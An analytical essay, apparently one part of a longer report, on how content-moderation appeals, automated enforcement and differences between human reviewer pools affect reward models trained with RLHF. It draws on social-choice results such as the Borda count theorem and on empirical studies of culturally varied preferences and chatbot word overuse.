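Appeals provide further evidence because someone outside the company reviews the post again. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act, reviews disputes between users and platforms. It assesses whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights, and its rulings are not binding. From April 2025 to March 2026, its staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where they could see the content, according to its *Transparency Report*.

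About half of these disputes concerned hate speech that a platform had left online. The Centre overturned 1,006 of 1,433 such decisions, or 70%. The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

None of these percentages is an error rate for the platform as a whole, because people contest decisions they think are wrong. Suppose a platform makes 10 million decisions, users contest 1,000 of them, and 590 turn out to be wrong. The overturn rate would be 59% whether the uncontested decisions contained no errors or a million. For scale, the Centre received about 12,400 eligible disputes in a year, while the eight platforms Trujillo and colleagues studied recorded 630 million restrictions in six months.

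The people who complain are also not typical users. Three organizations that campaign against hate speech or promote media diversity brought more than 1,000 of the cases in which the Centre reviewed content left online. The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions contested by digiQ, a Slovak group, and 64% of those contested by the Polish group NEVER AGAIN. The difference could reflect worse moderation in Slovak, or digiQ may have picked clearer violations. The gap between TikTok and YouTube is too large to be chance, but it too could reflect either the quality of moderation or the choice of cases, and the two companies also have different policies.

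The Centre could not examine most of its cases. It made 7,378 default decisions in the user's favour because the platform did not supply the content, mostly in disputes over suspended accounts. The 59% figure excludes these decisions. If platforms were less willing or able to supply some kinds of content than others, the remaining cases are a skewed sample even of the complaints.

The figures are also a poor measure of differences between review sites, because they do not show who made the original decision, or whether anyone did. The Centre says that most of the posts in digiQ's cases had either escaped the platforms' filters or never been assessed. Overturned decisions in those cases reflect failures of detection, so they are not evidence of how reviewers interpret the rules.

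When platforms had removed posts for selling restricted goods, the Centre disagreed in 65 of 100 cases, but it agreed in all 19 cases where they had left such posts up. For hate speech, it disagreed more often when platforms had left posts up (70%) than when they had removed them (45% of 77 cases). This is the pattern one would expect if platforms apply a stricter threshold than the Centre to restricted goods and a looser one to hate speech, although the selection of cases could also produce it.

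### Fewer reviewers, more automation

The companies are now reducing human review. In 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it turned to AI, The Media Leader reports. By the second half of that year, fully automated systems handled 91% of the restrictions TikTok recorded in the EU database. Meta announced a move to "AI-first enforcement" in March 2026. It did not disclose how many contract reviewers would lose their jobs, according to TechRound.

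Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the company compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers and uses the system only once it consistently outperforms existing methods. In early tests, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People will still write the policies, train and evaluate the systems, and make the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts.

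Automation should remove some differences between sites, since one model can apply the same threshold everywhere. It also makes the choice of reference reviewers more important. If Meta's most experienced reviewers mostly come from a few offices, their reading of an ambiguous rule could become the standard in every country.

Evidence from Europe suggests that people moderate more locally than machines do. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analyzed 439 million decisions that eight platforms recorded between September 2023 and January 2024. Platforms applied 99% of them across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. The other 4 million or so applied to particular countries. These were more likely to involve manual moderation and took longer. TikTok's decisions for France, for example, had a median delay of more than 30 days.

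This doesn't mean that reviewers in different countries disagreed about the rules, because a platform may restrict a post in one country when it is illegal only there, and such cases probably need a person who knows the local law. A reviewer can also make a decision that applies across Europe when a colleague would have decided differently. The labels "manual" and "automated" are also unreliable, especially for X, as Trujillo and colleagues later confirmed. Still, if platforms replace the people who make country-specific decisions, they may end up with fewer such decisions, even if no one intends it.

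The change also affects the supply of human judgments for training and testing. Experts will still produce some, but routine decisions by thousands of contract reviewers will become rarer. Meta's admission that many of these decisions did little to improve its filters suggests that the loss for training may be modest. The loss for testing could be greater, because reviewers who see only appeals and posts on which the AI has low confidence cannot find the errors it makes with high confidence. Estimating recall requires people to review a random sample of the posts that the system passed, in every language it covers.

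## What does a reward model learn, in theory, from reviewers with different standards?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The reviewer's identity is usually one example, and the date is another if it affects what people prefer.

In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students miss advice that could have determined whether they can afford college. The hidden context here is the customer's income.

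### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning, which fits scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a reviewer prefers it to another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

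Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equality between predicted and actual averages in 1929, while working on tournament results.

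Training a reward model matches each answer's overall win rate, but not necessarily the result for each pair. Suppose site 1 supplies 60% of the judgments and ranks three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, while site 2 supplies 40% and ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of judgments against B and 60% against C, so its summed chance of winning is 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which sums to 1.4. C wins 40% against A and none against B, which sums to 0.4. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A wins 60% of the judgments between the two.

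Solving for the best-fitting scores gives 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. These scores imply the following predictions:

| Comparison | Judgments that favour the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The next stage of training can turn a small lead in score into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, this training multiplies each answer's original frequency by e^(score / w), where w is the weight of the penalty for differing from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often and w is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 21 times as often as A.

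The ranking also depends on staffing. If site 1's share of the judgments is s, A's sum is 2s and B's is 2 − s, so A comes first only if s is above two thirds. If site 1 grew from 60% to 70% of the judgments, A would overtake B without any reviewer changing their mind. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours and red gets the highest Borda count, although three of them prefer blue to red.

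C affects the result even though it has no chance of winning. If reviewers compared only A and B, A would come first whenever site 1 supplied more than half of the judgments. If the comparisons also included C and a near copy of C, site 1 would need to supply more than three quarters. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this problem is realistic. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

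B may be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of judgments put A last. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that it can favour bland answers over those that some people love and others hate. A developer might reasonably want either A or B to win, but few would want the winner to depend on how many people each site employs or how many versions of C the model produced.

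### Exceptions to the theorem

Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats in a majority vote. If answer A beats both B and C, for example, it comes first.

This assumes that the vote reflects the whole workforce, which a small panel's vote may not. If the developer draws three reviewers at random for each comparison, a majority of the panel prefers A to B 64.8% of the time, just below the two thirds that A needs, so B still comes first. With panels of five, the figure rises to 68.3% and A comes first.

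*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if each pair is labeled by only one reviewer. But the majority is then just that reviewer's choice, which could differ from what most reviewers would have chosen.

The theorem also assumes that the model can score every answer independently. Real reward models score all answers with the same parameters, so changing one score affects others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that a reward model can then contradict the majority even when reviewers compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues describe how the model can even reverse a preference that every reviewer shares. This can happen when ranking that pair wrongly lets the model fit other comparisons better. The proof they present is for a simple linear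 model, but they cite later work that extends the result to richer models.

### When differences average out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a favourable case, in which the reward model ranks answers by their average value across all reviewers. They treat the value that a reviewer places on an answer as this average plus a personal deviation. The result holds if the deviations follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next, and if the distribution meets a mild technical condition, which the bell curve satisfies. Random lapses of attention come close to meeting these requirements.

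Real differences between reviewer pools often vary in size from answer to answer and follow patterns across similar answers. They vary in size because pools may agree about spam and disagree about religion. Davani and colleagues, for example, found that regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned social groups. They follow patterns because a pool applies the same standards to many answers. A pool that values brevity will rate many short answers higher than the average pool does, and one that finds sexual content especially harmful will mark down every answer that contains it. However, if a pool is equally strict about all answers, its strictness cancels out when two answers are compared.

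Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on simulated answers, numbered from 0 to 1. Answers below 0.8 were always worth their own number. Answers from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number half of the time and nothing otherwise, so their average value still equaled their number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average value. The answer numbered 1 has the highest average value, but its Borda count is no higher than that of an answer always worth about 0.45.

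More comparisons cannot correct this, because populations with different average values can produce identical data. The following example adapts a proof in *Distributional Preference Learning* to two sites. Suppose each site supplies half of the judgments and everyone values A at 0. If site 1 values B at 3 and site 2 values it at −1, B's average is 1 and B should rank above A. If the sites instead value B at 1 and −3, its average is −1 and B should rank below A. In both cases site 1 prefers B and site 2 prefers A, so exactly half of the judgments favour B.

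The learned ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In another example from the paper, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and everyone values C at 2. The average values are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and a majority prefers the more valuable answer in every pair. But each answer's chances of beating the other two add up to 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

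Halpern and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each reviewer are enough to identify the types of reviewer and how common each type is. How long a reviewer takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. Commercial reviewers typically make far more than two comparisons, so a developer may only need to record which judgments came from the same person.

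### Random or language-based assignment

What the model learns also depends on which site judges which items. If a developer assigns items to sites at random, an item's text is unrelated to which site judged it, and the model learns a blend of the sites' standards. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes this blend in a simplified setting, where each reviewer always picks the option they value more and each reviewer's share of the labels is the same for every kind of item. When the trained model chooses between two options in this setting, it has the same average effect on people's welfare as if it picked a reviewer at random for each decision and followed that person's preference.

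If each site judges only items in its own language, the language of a request identifies the site, so the site is no longer hidden context. A flexible enough reward model could then learn site 1's ranking in one language and site 2's in the other. In the earlier example, A would rank first in site 1's language and B in site 2's, regardless of each site's share of the workforce. This is a deduction from the theory, not an experimental result.

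The nearest evidence is in an appendix to *Distributional Preference Learning*. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which reviewers had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two parts contained different kinds of request, and reward models trained on both learned to apply the matching standard to each kind. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the type of request no longer revealed which standard applied. They give no figures for how well the models had separated the two standards before this change. The models had also relied on the type of request rather than its language, though language is probably at least as easy for a model to detect.

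Companies often assign reviews largely by language. NVIDIA had one contractor for its multilingual requests and another for everything else, and Meta routes most posts by language. This can preserve legitimate local differences, but it also preserves local mistakes, and both are hard to detect because different groups review few of the same items. The separation is unlikely to be complete, because several sites may review the same widely spoken language. Since the same reward model scores all the languages, it may also judge a language with few reviews largely by the standard it learned from a language with many.

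### The incentive to misreport

Borda count elections are vulnerable to tactical voting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models have the same weakness. In the example, site 1's reviewers want A to win but get B. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's sum would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 while A's stayed at 1.2, so A would win. They would not need to act together, because A wins if more than a third of them lie.

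*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for reviewers with diverse preferences can have the same problem. For one such method, a single dishonest reviewer can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, a reviewer who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by exaggerating a preference about something nobody actually cares about.

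Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k reviewers, any method that never rewards lying can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. For a pool of 40, about the size of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, that limit is one fortieth. They propose using the median of the reviewers' estimated preferences, which removes most of the incentive to lie under extra assumptions. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following a randomly chosen reviewer gives nobody a reason to lie, since a person's report matters only when they are chosen. RLHF loses this protection when it pushes a model towards the answer with the highest score.

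Hired reviewers probably have little reason to manipulate a model, because many do not know who the client is and contractors may penalize unusual answers. Tactical reporting seems more likely when a developer collects feedback from volunteers or the public, because campaigners could organize to influence the model.

### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much satisfaction users can lose when a developer learns only from comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means users could end up with half the average satisfaction that was possible.

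They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers with some randomness. A number β measures how reliably users choose the answer they value more. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks the better answer only 73% of the time when the two values differ by 0.2. For the same β, the formula gives about 2.5.

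The loss occurs because comparisons capture little about how strongly people feel. Suppose 11% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 89% value that answer at 0 and the others at 0.05. With β = 5, that answer wins about half of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the rest, although its average value is about 2.5 times as high.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. With β = 5, its worst-case distortion is somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4 if there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. Developers normally limit that movement, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The worst cases arise when reviewers mostly compare answers that the model rarely gives, because the reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the answers the model gives more often. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large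 the distortion can be when reviewers see answers in the same proportions as the model produces them.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. For the two sites, this means always giving A, because A wins 60% of the judgments against each alternative. Staffing still matters, but the threshold for site 1's share is now half instead of two thirds. Achieving the best worst-case guarantee for the average user can therefore mean ignoring site 2 entirely.

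These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. Their method, which serves different answers to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It extends the guarantee to every listed group, even if the groups overlap, but the developer must choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

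Gölz and colleagues also assume that the people making comparisons are a random sample of users. Developers often choose review sites for cost and language skills, so differences between reviewers and users can cause a further loss that distortion does not measure.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a single model for the group that it serves worst:

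1. The developer chooses a number of groups. An algorithm sorts reviewers into them by their judgments and trains a separate reward model for each group.
2. The algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current AI system the lowest average score.
3. It trains the system to improve that group's score, then returns to step 2.

In one experiment, a single reward model was trained on the preferences of two groups simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the preferences of both with about 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

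In one test, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin system to the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. Ordinary RLHF on data with a 2:1 majority scored 57.8% for the majority and 44% for the minority. With MaxMin, the majority's score fell by at most about one percentage point in any of the three pairs of groups tested. But each test used only 50 prompts, so small differences could be due to chance. Real reviewers would also be harder to sort than two simulated groups with clearly different instructions.

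In principle, the majority can lose much more. Suppose each site's satisfaction is 1 with its first choice, 0.5 with its second and 0 with its third. Ignoring the penalty for straying, the MaxMin solution is to give A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so that both sites get 0.67. Site sizes no longer matter, which solves the staffing problem. But if site 1 represented 99% of users, always giving A would produce an average satisfaction of 0.99, so protecting the other 1% would reduce the average by almost a third.

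Wojtowicz and colleagues treat this kind of protection as a special case of limiting harm. A developer can instead maximize average satisfaction while keeping every group at or above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, the model would give A and B equally often, and site 1's satisfaction would be 0.75.

The worst-off group can also be hard to identify. Comparisons determine only the differences between answers' scores, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores fits its judgments equally well but makes the group look better served. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that groups can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF. The sorting step also doesn't distinguish differences in values from mistakes, so the algorithm may well treat a site with an outdated guideline as its own group and train the system to satisfy it.

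## How does a model's behaviour change with the people who judged its outputs?

In theory, the mix of reviewers affects how a reward model ranks answers. Researchers can test whether this changes the finished system's output by training copies of the same model on different people's judgments and comparing what the copies write. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven open models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*.

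### Training on one group's ratings

The 1,095 participants, about half in the United States and half in Germany, rated an unfiltered chatbot's responses to questions about gender. Each person rated five responses, drawn at random from 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, with about three people judging each response.

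Ali and colleagues then trained the seven models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make higher-rated responses more likely without using a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

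| Ratings used for training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

A difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware responses in every hundred. That is more than half of the 0.083 increase from training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness. For toxicity, training on everyone's ratings lowered the score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

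These scores do not show that one group gives better feedback. Black and conservative participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, so the groups' standards differed somewhat. GPT-4o-mini will give higher scores to models trained by people whose standard matches the one it applies. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average, which is some reason to trust the scores in general but doesn't show which group's standard is closer to GPT-4o-mini's.

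Chance may also explain part of the differences. The 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings each for toxicity and emotional awareness, so their ratings can cover at most 39% of the responses. The two training sets in a comparison therefore differed in the responses they covered as well as in their raters. Using seven models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven learned from the same sets. Comparing two random groups of the same size would show how large a difference to expect by chance, but Ali and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

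### Germany and the United States

The paper doesn't compare models trained on ratings from different countries, but its supplement estimates how country affected the ratings themselves, after adjusting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Germans' odds of giving a higher rating were 7% lower than Americans' for toxicity, 14% lower for helpfulness, 2% lower for sensitivity, 11% lower for stereotypical bias and 8% higher for emotional awareness. None of these differences was statistically significant.

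The result is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Based on the reported p-value, the margin of error for Germans' odds of giving a higher toxicity rating runs from about 20% lower than Americans' to about 8% higher. Men's odds were 18% lower than women's, so the data cannot rule out a country difference as large as the gender difference. The Germans also read machine-translated responses, and the translation could have hidden a difference or created one. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, so similar ratings from the two are little evidence of how reviewers in Nairobi or Manila would rate.

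### What to do with conflicting ratings

Reviewers of the same response chose different points on the five-point scale about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this, using the toxicity ratings:

| Method | What the training set contained | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average | one label per response | −0.229 |
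| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | one label per response | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | one label per response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement is useful information, and that keeping it reduces toxicity 53% more than a majority vote does. But the training sets differed in size. The full set had 5,475 ratings for 1,761 responses. The paper gives no exact size for the consensus set, but if reviewers disagreed on 85% of responses, only about 260 were left. The small amount of data could be enough to explain the consensus set's poor result.

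Majority voting may have done poorly because three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, which makes the majority vote a random pick. This would explain why it did hardly better than using one person's rating. The amount of data is a less convincing explanation, because averaging also left one label per response and did much better.

Averaging also removes the disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the benefit seems to come mostly from using everyone's rating, whether or not the training set preserves the differences between them. A fall in toxicity also doesn't show whether the trained model retained minority views, and retaining them is the usual reason for preserving disagreement.

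The rating scale also affected how much training reduced toxicity. The reduction was 0.242 with five-point ratings and 0.198 when the researchers converted them to yes or no and dropped the neutral ones. This difference of 0.044 is slightly larger than the one between models trained on women's and men's ratings, although dropping the neutral ratings again meant less data. The training algorithm made more difference than the rating scale or the raters' gender. On the combined ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and an alternative called GRPO by only 0.020.

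### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Changing the question that reviewers answer can make a model stricter, even when the reviewers come from the same pool. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. For each set, two groups of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged 2,000 pictures or texts, with 20 people from each group judging each item.

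One group answered factual questions, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. If a person said that any of the three forbidden features was present, the researchers counted this as a violation. The other group read the rule and decided directly whether the item broke it. Since each rule depended only on the three features, the two methods should logically have given the same results.

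The factual answers produced more violations than direct judgments of the rule did. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. People who judged the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the factual group what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether an outfit suited an office or school, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

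The researchers trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels wrongly reported more violations. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding random errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data. For online comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model trained on factual labels improved it by 2.1%.

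Two contractors with equally careful staff could therefore produce a strict filter and a lenient one if the first gives reviewers a checklist of features and the second asks them whether the post breaks the rule. A developer that saw only the labels could easily mistake this difference in instructions for a cultural one.

### Reward models for single countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a reward model on a country's own data helps it predict the preferences of people there. The data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries discussed often controversial subjects with chatbots and scored the replies. The researchers took two existing "global" reward models, OpenAssistant's and the larger, more recent Tülu 3, and trained a separate version of each model for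 each of seven countries.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model favoured the reply the participant preferred. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Country | OpenAssistant, global | With the country's data | Tülu 3, global | With the country's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.54 | 60.03 | 63.64 | 63.64 |
| South Africa | 64.06 | 61.80 | 63.35 | 61.45 |
| New Zealand | 56.55 | 62.58 | 61.56 | 65.65 |
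| Australia | 59.61 | 59.93 | 66.18 | 65.04 |
| Mexico | 51.64 | 60.93 | 51.64 | 52.19 |
| Israel | 63.03 | 65.96 | 62.68 | 62.54 |
| Canada | 60.40 | 63.58 | 68.79 | 69.55 |
| Average | 58.55 | 62.12 | 62.55 | 62.86 |

Training on national data improved the older OpenAssistant model by 3.6 points on average but Tülu 3 by only 0.3, and it made both models worse for South Africa. It left the OpenAssistant model about as accurate as Tülu 3 was without it. Much of the OpenAssistant model's gain may therefore have come from learning to judge this kind of conversation rather than from learning anything about Chile or Mexico. Testing each country's model on the other countries' preferences would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report no such test.

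The averages also do not show where the models got worse. With national data, the OpenAssistant models correctly judged about 27% of the pairs that the global model had got wrong. The published figures imply that these models also misjudged about one in seven of the pairs that the global model had got right.

Oh and colleagues propose a method that does a little better. It drops the pairs that the global model already predicts, then gives less weight to those where the global model disagrees most strongly with the participant:

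weight = e^((score of preferred reply − score of rejected reply) / β), up to a maximum of 1

The scores come from the global model, and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair the global model gets wrong by one point has a weight of 0.37, and a pair it gets wrong by three points has a weight of 0.05. The best version raised the OpenAssistant average to 63.42. For Tülu 3, weighting without dropping any pairs worked best and reached 63.01, half a point above the global model.

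The reasoning is that a large disagreement is more likely to be an error than a cultural preference. Some of the most extreme cases support this, including a reply about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But the formula measures only the size of a disagreement, so it also gives less weight to strong convictions that set a country apart.

All the conversations were in English, even those from Chile, Mexico and Israel. The researchers included any country with more than 20 participants and reserved 15% of each country's participants for testing, so the results for the smallest countries may depend on a few people.

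### From the reward model to the finished model

A reward model can have strong preferences that never show up in the system it trains. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found a clear case in the reward model for the chatbot Starling. They took 554 Reddit questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and had the reward model score an answer naming each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking correlated closely (0.85) with Americans' opinions of countries in a 2023 Gallup poll.

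Yet the finished Starling chatbot ranked countries much as its base model had before any of this training. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training requests seldom asked for opinions about countries, so the reward model could not change the chatbot's answers about them. A reward model tuned to Chile or Canada might likewise have little effect on subjects that the training requests don't cover.

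They also tested whether turning a base model into a chatbot serves some users better than others. In one test, the model read a transcript of a word game in which one person gives clues and another guesses, and had to name the secret word. The base models did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. After chatbot training, the models improved for everyone but most for Americans, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17.1.

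Most of the gap in accuracy between varieties of English appeared when the models learned to imitate sample answers. In one case, this stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. The later stage, in which the models learned from preferences between answers, changed much less.

The dialect gap is poor evidence about reviewers because three of the four chatbots got their preference data from GPT-4, not from people. The fourth, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, used human reviewers, but Meta had not released the version from before the preference stage, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the reviewers' effect from that of the sample answers.

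The chatbots' opinions also moved towards American ones. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2 went from matching Nigerian opinion 2.5 points better than American opinion to matching it 3.5 points worse. All four chatbots moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Nigeria, Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. The shift also happened when GPT-4 gave the feedback, so it doesn't require a pool of American reviewers, although GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from its own training.

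Some unplanned effects were helpful. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, although the developers had aimed mainly at English. About 13% of one model's sample answers were in languages other than English.

### Did African reviewers teach chatbots to "delve"?

Scientists began to use certain words far more often after ChatGPT's release. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in 2024. In a *Guardian* column that year, the journalist Alex Hern linked the chatbot's word choices to outsourced workers in Africa. The theory is that "delve" is more common in Nigerian English, reviewers there rewarded answers that sounded natural to them, and the chatbot learned to use the word.

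*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) provides only weak evidence against the first step. Juzek and Ward searched texts in different varieties of English for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety, including Nigerian English. However, most varieties had only about a million words of text. "Delve" appears about twice per million words in a large collection made up mostly of news, so samples this small could easily miss a doubling in one country.

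There is better evidence that later training, rather than the original web text, encourages words typical of AI. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continued the same scientific abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, while the version further trained on sample answers and preferences used it 51.4 times. Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the further-trained version. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the preferences, because the two versions differed in several ways.

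In the 2024 study, Juzek and Ward tested whether reviewers prefer these words by showing people in India pairs of abstracts on the same research, one with the overused words and one without. When "delve" was in the first sentence, participants preferred the version without the overused words about 58% of the time, perhaps because they had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. They had no clear preference in the other pairs.

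The 2025 experiment came closer to Hern's theory. Of its 400 participants, 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. They chose the abstract with more AI-favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but the test behind that claim treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person supplied up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between items. It gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result could easily be a true 50%. (The significance reported for that analysis compares the preference with zero, when the relevant comparison is with a coin toss.)

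If the preference is real, it could be harmful even though it is small. A reward model that predicted it exactly would score the wordier abstract about 0.1 points higher. In the idealized RLHF described earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1, training would multiply the ratio of the wordier style to the plainer one by about 2.6.

Neither experiment can show whether African English is responsible. The 2025 study left out "delve" and the other best-known AI words because participants might recognize them. It also had no participants from Britain or the United States, who might have the same slight preference. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Reviewers tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more popular before chatbots appeared. Hurried reviewers may also treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, wherever they live.

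Chatbots' vocabulary has also changed quickly. When Juzek and Ward gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini the same summaries, the newer model used "delves" less often (23 times per million words, down from 183) and "underscores" more often (1,049, up from 60). OpenAI may have intervened, or reviewers may have tired of "delves". A regional dialect is unlikely to have changed that fast, so dialect alone does not explain both words well.

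Explanations of other verbal habits have similar weaknesses. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' overuse of emphatic corrections such as "not a setback, but an opportunity". It says RLHF is probably the decisive source, but calls this an inference because it compares chatbots with people and not with base models. It also points to advertising and motivational posts in the original training text, which could produce the habit without any influence from reviewers.

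Training done after the base model is built probably contributes to models' overuse of words like "delve", and human preferences may be part of the reason. So far, there is little direct evidence that the words come from African reviewers' English.

### The missing experiment

Few experiments vary only the region of the reviewers and then measure the finished model. To isolate the effect of region, researchers would have pools in, say, Kenya, India and the United States judge the same pairs of answers, with the same guideline, form and pay. They would then train a separate copy of the same model on each pool's judgments. They would also train copies on random halves of a single pool, to measure how much two models differ when their reviewers come from the same region. People from each region would then judge the finished models, since a single automated judge could favour one pool's standard.

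The answers would also have to differ in ways that matter to the reviewers. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 21 leading models had much less varied preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. If both answers in a pair reflect much the same outlook, reviewers with very different values can only choose between two versions of it, and the models trained on their choices may differ very little.

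## Can gaps between reviewers' standards make a model less safe?

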